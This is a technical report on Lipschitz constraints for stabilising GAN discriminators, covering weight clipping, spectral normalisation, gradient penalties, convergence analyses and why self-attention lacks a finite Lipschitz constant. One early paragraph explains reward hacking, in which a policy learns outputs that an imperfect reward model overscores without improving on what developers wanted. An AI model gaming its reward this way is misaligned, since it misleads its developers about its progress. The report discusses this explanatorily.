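# Lipschitz constraints for stabilising transformer discriminators, critics and learned rewards

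## What are discriminators, and how do Lipschitz constraints limit them?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and scores how real it looks. Training pushes the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples that score as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

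GANs are known for unstable training. One standard remedy is a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast the discriminator's score can change as its input changes. Most methods for imposing this constraint were designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, compute the score differently, which affects what each method can guarantee.

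### The adversarial game

Let $x$ be a real sample, $z$ a draw of random noise and $G(z)$ the sample that the generator makes from it. The discriminator first computes a raw score $f(x)$, which can be any number, and a sigmoid function then squashes it into a probability $D(x)$ between 0 and 1 that the sample is real. The two networks play a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

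Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity. Then it draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, and some later methods use five.

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{data}(x)/(p_{data}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated samples. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game is at its optimum when the generator matches the data exactly, which makes this output 1/2 everywhere. They also proved that training reaches this optimum, assuming each step can adjust the generator's probability distribution directly. Real training adjusts network weights instead,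 and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence result does not apply in that case because it depends on convexity.

No real image ever enters the generator's update. In the words of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the discriminator "serves as objective" for the generator. The chain rule makes this concrete. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\ell$ for the loss that it minimises, its gradient for one sample is

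$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f(G_\theta(z))\big) = \ell'(f)\,\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=G_\theta(z)}$$

The last factor, $\nabla_x f$, is the slope of the score with respect to the input, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It is the generator's only source of information about which direction to change its samples in. If it vanishes, the generator stops learning. If it is very large, the generator's updates are also very large, and if its direction changes after every discriminator step, the direction of the updates changes too.

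### How training fails

In one common failure, the discriminator separates real from generated samples almost perfectly. Its loss (the negative of the quantity above) is $\log 4$, about 1.39, when it outputs 1/2 for every sample, and falls to zero when the separation is perfect. A loss near zero can mean that the generator has nothing left to learn from, although in most of machine learning it is a good sign. With the original loss, the factor $\ell'(f)$ equals $-D$, so a generated sample with a raw score of −10 has $D \approx 0.00005$ and contributes almost nothing to the generator's gradient.

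Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed that the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, which makes the factor $-(1-D)$, close to −1 for the same sample. This fixes $\ell'$ but does not change $\nabla_x f$. When real and generated samples occupy regions that do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* that this discriminator's derivative with respect to its input is zero, so the generator's training stops.

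The other failure is oscillation. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) explain how it happens in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* While the generated samples lie to one side of the real data, the discriminator builds a slope that moves them towards the data. The slope is steepest just as the samples reach the data, so it carries them past. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the cycle starts again from the other side.

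Training can also fail through mode collapse, where the generator produces a few prototype samples over and over. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the loss, because if a single boundary separates all the real samples from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary, without having to cover the variety of the data.

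### Two meanings of "critic"

Many papers call the discriminator a critic. The name comes from the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant that drops the sigmoid and trains on the raw score. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that the network is called a critic because it no longer learns to classify. In reinforcement learning, however, a critic is a network that predicts how much future reward an agent will collect. Its predictions guide updates to the policy, the model that chooses the agent's actions. This report calls the WGAN network a discriminator and the reinforcement-learning network a value function.

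This matters for AI alignment because the reward models that developers use to align language models are also learned scorers, and training pushes another network, the policy, to score highly on them. If a reward model scores some outputs too highly, the policy can learn to produce those outputs and raise its reward without getting better at anything its developers wanted. This failure is known as reward hacking.

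### Inside a transformer discriminator

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. For text, each token represents a word or part of a word. For an image, the network cuts the picture into square patches and flattens each patch into a vector. A 32-by-32 colour image cut into 4-by-4 patches gives 64 tokens of 48 numbers each. A learned linear map converts each token to the network's working width, and the network adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for order.

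Next comes self-attention. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices turn it into queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right)V$$

where $d_K$ is the length of a key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every token's query with every token's key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, so that comparisons of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Each token's output is then the average of all the value vectors under its own weights. In practice several such "heads" run in parallel, and the layer joins their outputs.

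The network adds the attention output back to its input through a residual connection, giving $X + \text{Attention}(X)$. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately with a small two-layer network, and it has its own residual connection. Layer normalisation, before or after each of these steps, shifts and rescales each token's vector to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a learned scale and offset. The attention and feed-forward layers together form one block, and a transformer stacks many blocks. A final linear layer maps either the average of the tokens or one special summary token to a single number, the raw score $f(x)$.

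Researchers added self-attention to GANs before they built GANs from whole transformers. In *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019) inserted a self-attention layer into both the generator and the discriminator of an otherwise convolutional GAN. Convolutional GANs often drew dogs with convincing fur but no clearly separate feet, and the team suspected that local filters had trouble coordinating distant parts of an image. They multiplied the attention output by a learned factor, initially zero, and added the result to the layer's input, so the network starts out purely convolutional and brings in attention gradually. Experiments on such hybrids are only indirect evidence about discriminators built entirely from transformer blocks.

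The property of self-attention that matters most for Lipschitz constraints is that its averaging weights depend on the input, whereas a convolutional or linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. This dependence is why standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs:

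$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\|x-y\|}$$

A function is $K$-Lipschitz if the difference between its outputs at any two inputs is at most $K$ times the distance between those inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $K$. If two images are a distance of 0.5 apart and a discriminator's scores for them differ by 3, its Lipschitz constant is at least 6. The constant can depend on the range of inputs. The function $3x$ has constant 3 everywhere, but $x^2$ has constant 2 between −1 and 1 and no finite constant on the whole number line, because its slope keeps growing. Any claim that a network is Lipschitz therefore needs to specify the range of inputs.

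If a score $f$ is differentiable on the whole input space, its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the gradient $\nabla_x f$ at any input. This gradient also trains the generator, so bounding the constant bounds the size of the generator's training signal.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), so practical methods rely on upper bounds or samples. The upper bounds follow from two rules. When one layer feeds another, their combined constant is at most the product of their individual constants. When a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, the resulting constant is at most 1 plus the layer's own. Bounds for residual networks therefore loosen quickly with depth. If ten layers in a row each have constant 1 before the residual connection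 is added, their combined bound is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

### Constraining the weights

The WGAN could not do without a constraint. Its discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, roughly the least cost of moving one heap of probability onto the other, through the formula

$$\max_{\text{Lip}(f)\le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))]$$

Without the limit on $f$ there would be no maximum, since multiplying every score by ten makes the difference ten times larger. The original WGAN enforced the limit by weight clipping. After each update, every weight $w$ goes back into a small interval:

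$$w \leftarrow \max(-c, \min(c, w))$$

A typical $c$ is 0.01. An $m \times n$ matrix whose entries are at most $c$ in absolute value cannot stretch any vector by more than a factor of $c\sqrt{mn}$, which is 5.12 for a 512-by-512 matrix with $c = 0.01$. Clipping therefore bounds the function's Lipschitz constant, but the bound depends on the architecture and is not chosen directly.

Weight clipping also works poorly. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped discriminators learned very simple functions even on toy data, and that their weights piled up at $-c$ and $c$, the ends of the clipping interval. In 12-layer networks, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three values of $c$ they tried.

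Spectral normalisation (SN) controls the stretching itself. The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and SN divides each weight matrix by it:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Every linear layer then has Lipschitz constant 1. If the activation functions also have constant 1 or less, as ReLU does, the multiplication rule gives $\text{Lip}(f) \le 1$ for the whole network. Miyato and colleagues stress that SN only rescales the matrix. A matrix that stretches by 3 in one direction and by 1 in another stretches by 1 and 1/3 after SN, so the discriminator can still use both directions to tell samples apart.

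Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly at every step would cost too much, so implementations estimate it by power iteration. The method keeps two unit vectors $u$ and $v$, random at first, and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = u^{\top}Wv$$

Each round turns the vectors further towards the direction in which $W$ stretches most. If $W$ stretches by 3 and by 1 along its two axes, and $u$ starts halfway between them, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Convergence is slower when the two largest stretching factors are close. One round per update is enough during training, according to the survey *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021), because the weights change only slightly between updates and each update reuses the vectors from the last.

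This procedure is approximate in two ways. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ can never exceed the true norm, so the normalised matrix has a norm of 1 or slightly more (1.05 in the example after one round). For convolutions, Miyato and colleagues flatten the filter into an ordinary matrix, whose norm differs from that of the actual convolution by a factor that depends on stride and padding.

### Penalising the gradient

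Gradient penalties leave the weights alone and add a term to the discriminator's loss. The best known comes from Gulrajani and colleagues, and the resulting method goes by the name WGAN-GP:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\,G(z)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so each $\hat{x}$ lies on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in all their experiments. They chose these lines because the ideal WGAN discriminator has a slope of exactly 1 along lines that join matching real and generated points, so the penalty applies to slopes below 1 as well as above it. The penalty also rules out batch normalisation in the discriminator, because batch normalisation makes each score depend on the other samples in the batch. They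 recommend layer normalisation instead, which transformers already use.

Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simpler penalties, R1 on real data and R2 on generated data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2_{x=G(z)}\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the R1 and R2 penalties. Both push the discriminator's slope towards 0, whereas WGAN-GP pushes it towards 1. Once the generator matches the data, a flat discriminator leaves the generator unchanged, while one with a slope of 1 keeps moving it. The convergence proofs for R1 and R2 build on this difference.

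All three penalties require more compute than SN. The algorithm must compute the input gradient, which takes a full forward and backward pass, and then differentiate through that computation to update the weights.

### Everywhere, or only at the samples

Weight clipping and SN bound the discriminator's slope at every input, provided that the network consists of linear layers and activation functions with bounded slope. WGAN-GP, R1 and R2 only discourage steep slopes, and only at the points where training measures them. Wu, Shuai and colleagues call the first kind of constraint hard and the second soft in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A soft constraint is one term in the loss, so the discriminator will still become steep at a sampled point if this lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty doesn't directly limit the slope between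 sampled points, and the region that WGAN-GP and R2 penalise moves as the generator changes.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much the choice of points can matter. They trained a small convolutional GAN, without normalisation layers, on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged quickly, and no value of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this with their preferred variant of the loss. Each time, the discriminator's gradient exploded on the generated samples, where R1 does not act. Adding R2 stabilised training but did not cure mode collapse. With the classic GAN loss and both penalties, the generator still produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. It produced all of them after they switched to a loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

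The hard methods also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues argue that when every layer has a constant of at most 1, the constant of the whole network tends to shrink with each added layer, which leaves a deep discriminator flatter than intended and less able to separate samples. For transformers, the proviso about linear layers matters more, because self-attention is not a linear layer followed by an activation function. Dividing $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by their spectral norms therefore does not by itself bound the score. A gradient penalty makes no assumption about the network's architecture. It needs only the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which is as easy to compute for a transformer as for a convolutional network.

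### Measuring the result

Most comparisons of these methods on images report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. The procedure passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier that has already finished its training, and records the features that it computes for each image. It then summarises each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and measures the distance between the two summaries, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated images:

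$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and identical summaries give zero. Huang and colleagues report an FID of 2.75 for their model on photographs of faces at 256-by-256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by damaging images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

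FID measures the quality and variety of samples at one moment, not the stability of training. A run that peaks and then deteriorates can still have a good reported FID if the score comes from its best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the best FID from runs of a million iterations. Their separate training curves show that, in one configuration with SN in both networks, sample quality began to drop at iteration 260,000.

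## Why should limiting the discriminator's slope stabilise training?

There are two separate arguments for limiting the discriminator's slope. The first is that, under a Lipschitz constraint, the optimal discriminator's gradient at a generated sample points towards real data. The second is that some penalties stop the generator and discriminator from circling around the solution. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and one can apply to a method when the other doesn't.

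### The constraint as part of a distance

The direction argument began with the Wasserstein distance that a WGAN estimates. Formally, it is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

$$W(p_{data}, p_g) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|$$

The transport plan $\pi$ pairs real samples $x$ with generated samples $y$ in a way that accounts for all the probability in both distributions. Searching over all plans is intractable. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced this search with the maximum over 1-Lipschitz discriminators, which equals $W$ by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

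Half of the theorem takes one line. For any plan $\pi$ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(x)-f(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|x-y\|$$

so the gap in scores can never exceed the cost of transport. The inequality is where the slope limit enters. The harder half is that some $f$ reaches the bound. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the smallest case, with all real data at 0 and all generated data at $t > 0$. The only plan moves everything a distance $t$, and the function $f(x) = -x$ scores 0 on the real data and $-t$ on the generated data, a gap of exactly $t$. If the limit were $K$ instead of 1, the gap would be $Kt$.

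The Wasserstein distance gives the generator a better training signal than the divergence behind the original GAN loss. Suppose the real samples lie along a vertical line and the generated samples lie along a parallel line $\theta$ away. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original loss measures when the discriminator is optimal, is $\log 2$ whenever the lines are apart and 0 when they coincide. Its gradient is therefore zero while the lines are apart, so the generator can't use it to move them closer. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the Wasserstein distance with respect to the generator's weights equals the gradient the generator receives from an optimal slope-limited discriminator, wherever both exist.

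The assumption that the discriminator is optimal is hard to satisfy. Arjovsky and colleagues took five discriminator steps per generator step and enforced the constraint by weight clipping, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. WGAN-GP doesn't compute the Wasserstein distance $W$ exactly either, because it applies its penalty along lines between random pairs of samples rather than the pairs matched by the optimal transport plan. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019) conclude in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective* that WGAN-GP gives only a lower bound on $W$.

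Sources also disagree about mode collapse. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the discriminator to optimality makes collapse impossible, because collapse is the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator. *From Approximation to Emergence* counters that the Wasserstein objective neither removes mode collapse nor makes the problem convex. In a comparison that Huang and colleagues compiled on their dataset of 1,000 kinds of image, WGAN-GP produced 959 kinds, while DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN without a Lipschitz constraint, produced 99. The networks differed in other ways too, but the result is more consistent with a large reduction in collapse than with its elimination.

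### Which way the slope points

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, found that the slope limit, rather than the Wasserstein distance, is what helps training. Without a limit, the optimal score at each point depends only on the two densities at that point. For the original GAN loss, that score is $\log(p_{data}(x)/p_g(x))$. If a generated sample lies away from all real samples, the scores around it carry no information about where the real data are. Zhou and colleagues call this problem "gradient uninformativeness". It differs from a vanishing gradient because the gradient can be any size and still not point towards the real data.

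They showed that even the Wasserstein distance can have this problem. A weaker form of the duality restricts the score difference only between a real sample and a generated one, and its maximum is still exactly $W$. For two parallel lines a distance of 1 apart, a function that equals 1 on the real line and 0 on the generated line reaches this maximum, whatever its values elsewhere. A discriminator could therefore measure the distance exactly without giving the generator a direction to move in.

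Their remedy adds $\lambda\,\text{Lip}(f)^2$ to the discriminator's loss, which can be chosen from a wide range. The loss on generated samples must rise with the score, the loss on real samples must fall with it, both must be convex, and their slopes must cancel at some score. The original GAN loss meets these conditions. If at least one of the two parts is strictly convex, there is exactly one optimal discriminator. The WGAN loss is linear, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and in their experiments the WGAN's scores oscillated during training.

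At the discriminator's optimum, the gradient at a generated sample $x$ outside the real data points straight at a real sample $y$. Lowering the score of $x$ would reduce the discriminator's loss, and only the Lipschitz term can prevent this. Some real sample $y$ must therefore score higher than $x$ by exactly $\text{Lip}(f)\,\|y-x\|$. A function that rises by the maximum amount between two points must rise at its maximum slope all the way along the line between them, so the gradient at $x$ follows that line towards $y$.

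Zhou and colleagues also proved that the game has a single equilibrium, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is completely flat. The discriminator flattens because its Lipschitz constant is penalised. In a WGAN, every 1-Lipschitz function is optimal once the distributions match, so nothing flattens the discriminator.

Zhou and colleagues checked the direction result using ten photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as the real data and ten fixed noise images as the generated data. Adding increasing multiples of the gradient to a noise image turned it into one of the photographs. In full training runs on CIFAR-10, the original GAN loss with their penalty reached an FID of 16.47, compared with 18.35 for the WGAN's linear loss with the same penalty. Two losses that violate their conditions did about as well, at 15.90 and 16.52. These runs are evidence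 that the WGAN loss is unnecessary, but they do not test the constraint itself, because every run used it. The penalty was also approximate. $\text{Lip}(f)$ cannot be computed in practice, so they used the largest gradient found at points sampled between real and generated images.

The size of the limit also matters, because a tighter limit can give the generator a stronger signal. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas give an example with real samples at 1, generated samples at −1, and a discriminator that outputs the sigmoid of $wx$. The discriminator is steepest at $x = 0$, where its slope is $w/4$. A limit of 1 allows $w = 4$ and leaves a slope of 0.07 at the generated samples. A limit of 2 allows $w = 8$, which separates the samples better, but the slope at the generated samples falls to about 0.003.

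*Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) proves that as the slope limit grows, the optimal constrained discriminator converges to the optimal unconstrained one, if the ratio of the two densities stays bounded. A very large Lipschitz constant may therefore constrain the discriminator very little, so proving that a network's constant is finite is not enough.

### A GAN with two parameters

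These results all assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum before the generator moves. In practice, the two networks take turns, each taking a few small steps. Mescheder and colleagues studied this case with the Dirac-GAN, an example small enough to solve by hand. All real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator's raw score is $f(x) = \psi x$, so $\psi$ is its slope. The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

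Write $s$ for the sigmoid function. With the original GAN loss, the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

$$V(\theta,\psi) = \log\tfrac{1}{2} + \log\big(1 - s(\psi\theta)\big)$$

If the steps are very small, the two parameters move according to

$$\dot\theta = s(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = -s(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

Near the solution $s$ is close to 1/2, and the motion is approximately linear:

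$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot\theta\\ \dot\psi\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $\pm i/2$. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so training circles the solution at a constant distance. The distance also stays constant far from the solution, because the rate of change of $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is $2s\theta\psi - 2s\theta\psi = 0$. A generator that starts at $\theta = 1$ with a flat discriminator reaches the data when the slope reaches −1, overshoots to $\theta = -1$, and comes back.

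Finite step sizes can make this worse. If both parameters update at once with learning rate $h$, each step near the solution multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$. At $h = 0.1$, the distance grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps. If the parameters update alternately with a small learning rate, they keep cycling instead. The generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to counter vanishing gradients gives the same eigenvalues. Mescheder and colleagues found that training with it converges, but extremely slowly, with the distance shrinking like $1/\sqrt{t}$ in continuous time.

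R1 changes the picture. The discriminator's slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's motion. The eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}$$

For every positive $\gamma$ the real parts are negative, so training converges if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough.

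| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | circles |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.433i | spirals inwards |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | moves in without rotating |
| 2 | −0.134 and −1.866 | moves in without rotating, but slowly in one direction |

At $\gamma = 0.5$, one full turn takes about 14.5 units of time (the number of steps times the learning rate). Over that turn, the distance shrinks to $e^{-0.25 \times 14.5}$, or about 2.7%, of its starting value. Raising $\gamma$ beyond 1 slows the final approach, because the penalty then keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator receives little signal.

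### A cap does not damp the rotation

Suppose a cap of $|\psi| \le 1$ replaces the penalty, as in weight clipping. Near the solution $|\psi|$ is far below 1, so the cap never acts. The equations of motion are the same as with no constraint, the eigenvalues are still $\pm i/2$, and an orbit of radius 0.5 continues forever. An orbit that starts at $\theta = 3$ with a flat discriminator does hit the cap. In the small-step limit, it shrinks to radius 1 and then keeps circling there. The cap therefore bounds the size of the generator's updates but, unlike the penalty, does not damp orbits that stay within it.

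Mescheder and colleagues used this observation to prove that a WGAN with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator steps generally does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. If it did, $|\psi|$ would eventually stay below 1 and the cap would have no effect. Each simultaneous update would then multiply the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. This factor is greater than 1, so the distance would grow, which contradicts convergence. A similar argument covers alternating updates.

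In this example, SN fixes the steepness of the slope instead of only capping it. Dividing the single weight by its own size leaves a slope of either 1 or −1, so the discriminator can never become flat. The example shows that a bound on the slope doesn't by itself determine whether training will converge. It doesn't establish how SN behaves in practice, because a deep network with SN can still be flat around the data, for instance if its activation functions are switched off there.

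WGAN-GP also fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN, but for a different reason. Its penalty, $\lambda(|\psi|-1)^2$, pulls the slope $\psi$ towards 1 or −1. Close to the solution, it pushes $\psi$ away from zero with a strength of nearly $2\lambda$, however small $\psi$ is, so the discriminator's steps never shrink to zero. This result, too, assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of updates. Mescheder and colleagues say WGAN-GP might converge if the discriminator stayed exactly optimal or if the two networks learned at suitably different speeds. They also acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, which their analysis does not explain, though a generator that hovers near the data can still produce good samples.

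### From the example to real networks

Mescheder and colleagues then proved a general theorem: with R1 or R2, gradient descent converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough, and the distance shrinks at least geometrically. The theorem assumes that

- some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the matching discriminator outputs zero on and around the data;
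- the loss is curved in the right way at zero, as the original GAN loss is;
- the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data, and the sets of equivalent solutions are smooth.

The theorem covers data that lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, as natural images are thought to do. Training without a penalty can fail on such data. Even when the generator is already perfect, nothing in the original loss discourages the discriminator from sloping away from the surface at right angles, whereas R1 penalises such slopes.

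Convergence near a solution does not prevent mode collapse. For that, Huang and colleagues used a relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) introduced in *The relativistic discriminator*. It applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores:

$$\min_G \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log s\big(f(x) - f(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The sigmoid's output is now the estimated probability that the real sample is more realistic than the generated one. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that raising the scores of generated samples should lower the estimated realism of real ones, because half of each batch is generated, but in the original loss it doesn't. The WGAN loss, which is the special case without a sigmoid, already compares real and generated scores.

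Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, proved that a class of losses that includes the original GAN loss has exponentially many bad basins, regions of the loss surface that correspond to mode collapse, while the relativistic loss has none. But the absence of bad basins doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will converge. On the Dirac-GAN, the real score is always 0, so the relativistic loss differs from the original only by a constant, and the parameters move in the same circles during training.

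Huang and colleagues therefore combined the relativistic loss with R1 and R2, and called the result R3GAN. They proved that it converges locally under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues used. The one notable change is that the discriminator may output any constant on the data, because only differences in score matter. The theorem holds with either penalty alone, but in their experiment with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged with R1 alone.

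Their explanation is that the theorem applies only near the solution, and early training is far from it. When real and generated samples are far apart, a powerful discriminator can be flat at every real sample and steep everywhere else, so R1 has little effect at the generated samples, where the generator gets its training signal. With both penalties, the average squared gradients on real and generated samples stayed roughly equal even early in training. This balance is desirable according to an earlier analysis by Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas, in which a relativistic discriminator maximises its margin (roughly the distance from the samples to its decision boundary) only if the two gradients are of similar size.

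It is less clear how many GANs need both penalties. Mescheder and colleagues trained convolutional GANs stably with R1 alone on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on faces at 1024-by-1024 pixels. Huang and colleagues themselves trained a stripped-down StyleGAN2 stably with R1 alone on 256-by-256 faces. Switching that model to their loss improved its FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and their changes to the convolutional architecture then lowered it to 7.05. The second penalty seems to be a precaution whose value depends on the network and the data, and most of R3GAN's gain in image quality came from the architecture changes.

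### What the proofs leave out for transformers

None of these theorems mentions attention. The local convergence results assume nothing about how the discriminator computes its score, so a transformer could in principle satisfy their conditions, but neither paper checks whether one does. R3GAN is a convolutional network without attention or normalisation layers. Researchers have since trained large discriminators with the same two penalties, but the theorem gives no estimate of how close to the solution training must start. The results of Zhou and colleagues depend more on the architecture, because their penalty is on the Lipschitz constant, and standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

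The assumption that the generator can match the data exactly is also doubtful for any real image collection. If the generator can't, the discriminator always has some difference to detect, and a flat discriminator is no longer the best response. Mescheder and colleagues left this case open.

The proofs also describe plain gradient descent, whereas transformers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients (momentum) and divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. The proofs rely on steps shrinking in proportion to the gradient near a solution, which Adam's steps need not do. Huang and colleagues used Adam with momentum switched off because they expected momentum to worsen the dynamics. Finally, the theorems use exact averages over all real and generated samples, but training estimates the loss and the penalties from small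 random batches. Mescheder and colleagues left the effect of finite samples for future work.

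## Is self-attention Lipschitz, and what does normalising its weights guarantee?

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over all inputs. It is Lipschitz if the tokens stay within a fixed distance of zero, but the known bounds grow with at least the square of that distance. Spectral normalisation of the weights therefore can't bound a transformer discriminator's slope by itself. Some modified attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the provable bounds for whole transformers are mostly too large to limit much.

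### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Standard attention compares queries and keys by their dot product. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless one of its weight matrices is zero.

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens, let $w$ be the query weight times the key weight, and set the value weight to 1. The output for token $i$ is

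$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{w x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{w x_i x_k}}$$

When $x_i = 0$, the slope of this output in the token's own value is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n} + w\,\text{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The variance of the tokens has no upper limit, so the slope has none either.

Suppose the three tokens are 0, $a$ and $-a$, and all weights equal 1. The tokens' variance is $2a^2/3$, so the derivative of the first token's output with respect to that token is $(2a^2+1)/3$. This is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$.

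The square comes from two effects. The first token's query is 0, so all its comparisons are 0 and each token gets a weight of 1/3. If the first token moves to a small value $\delta$, its comparisons with the other two become $\delta a$ and $-\delta a$, so weight shifts from one to the other at a rate proportional to $a$. The values of those two tokens are $2a$ apart, which contributes the second factor of $a$. With $a = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5.

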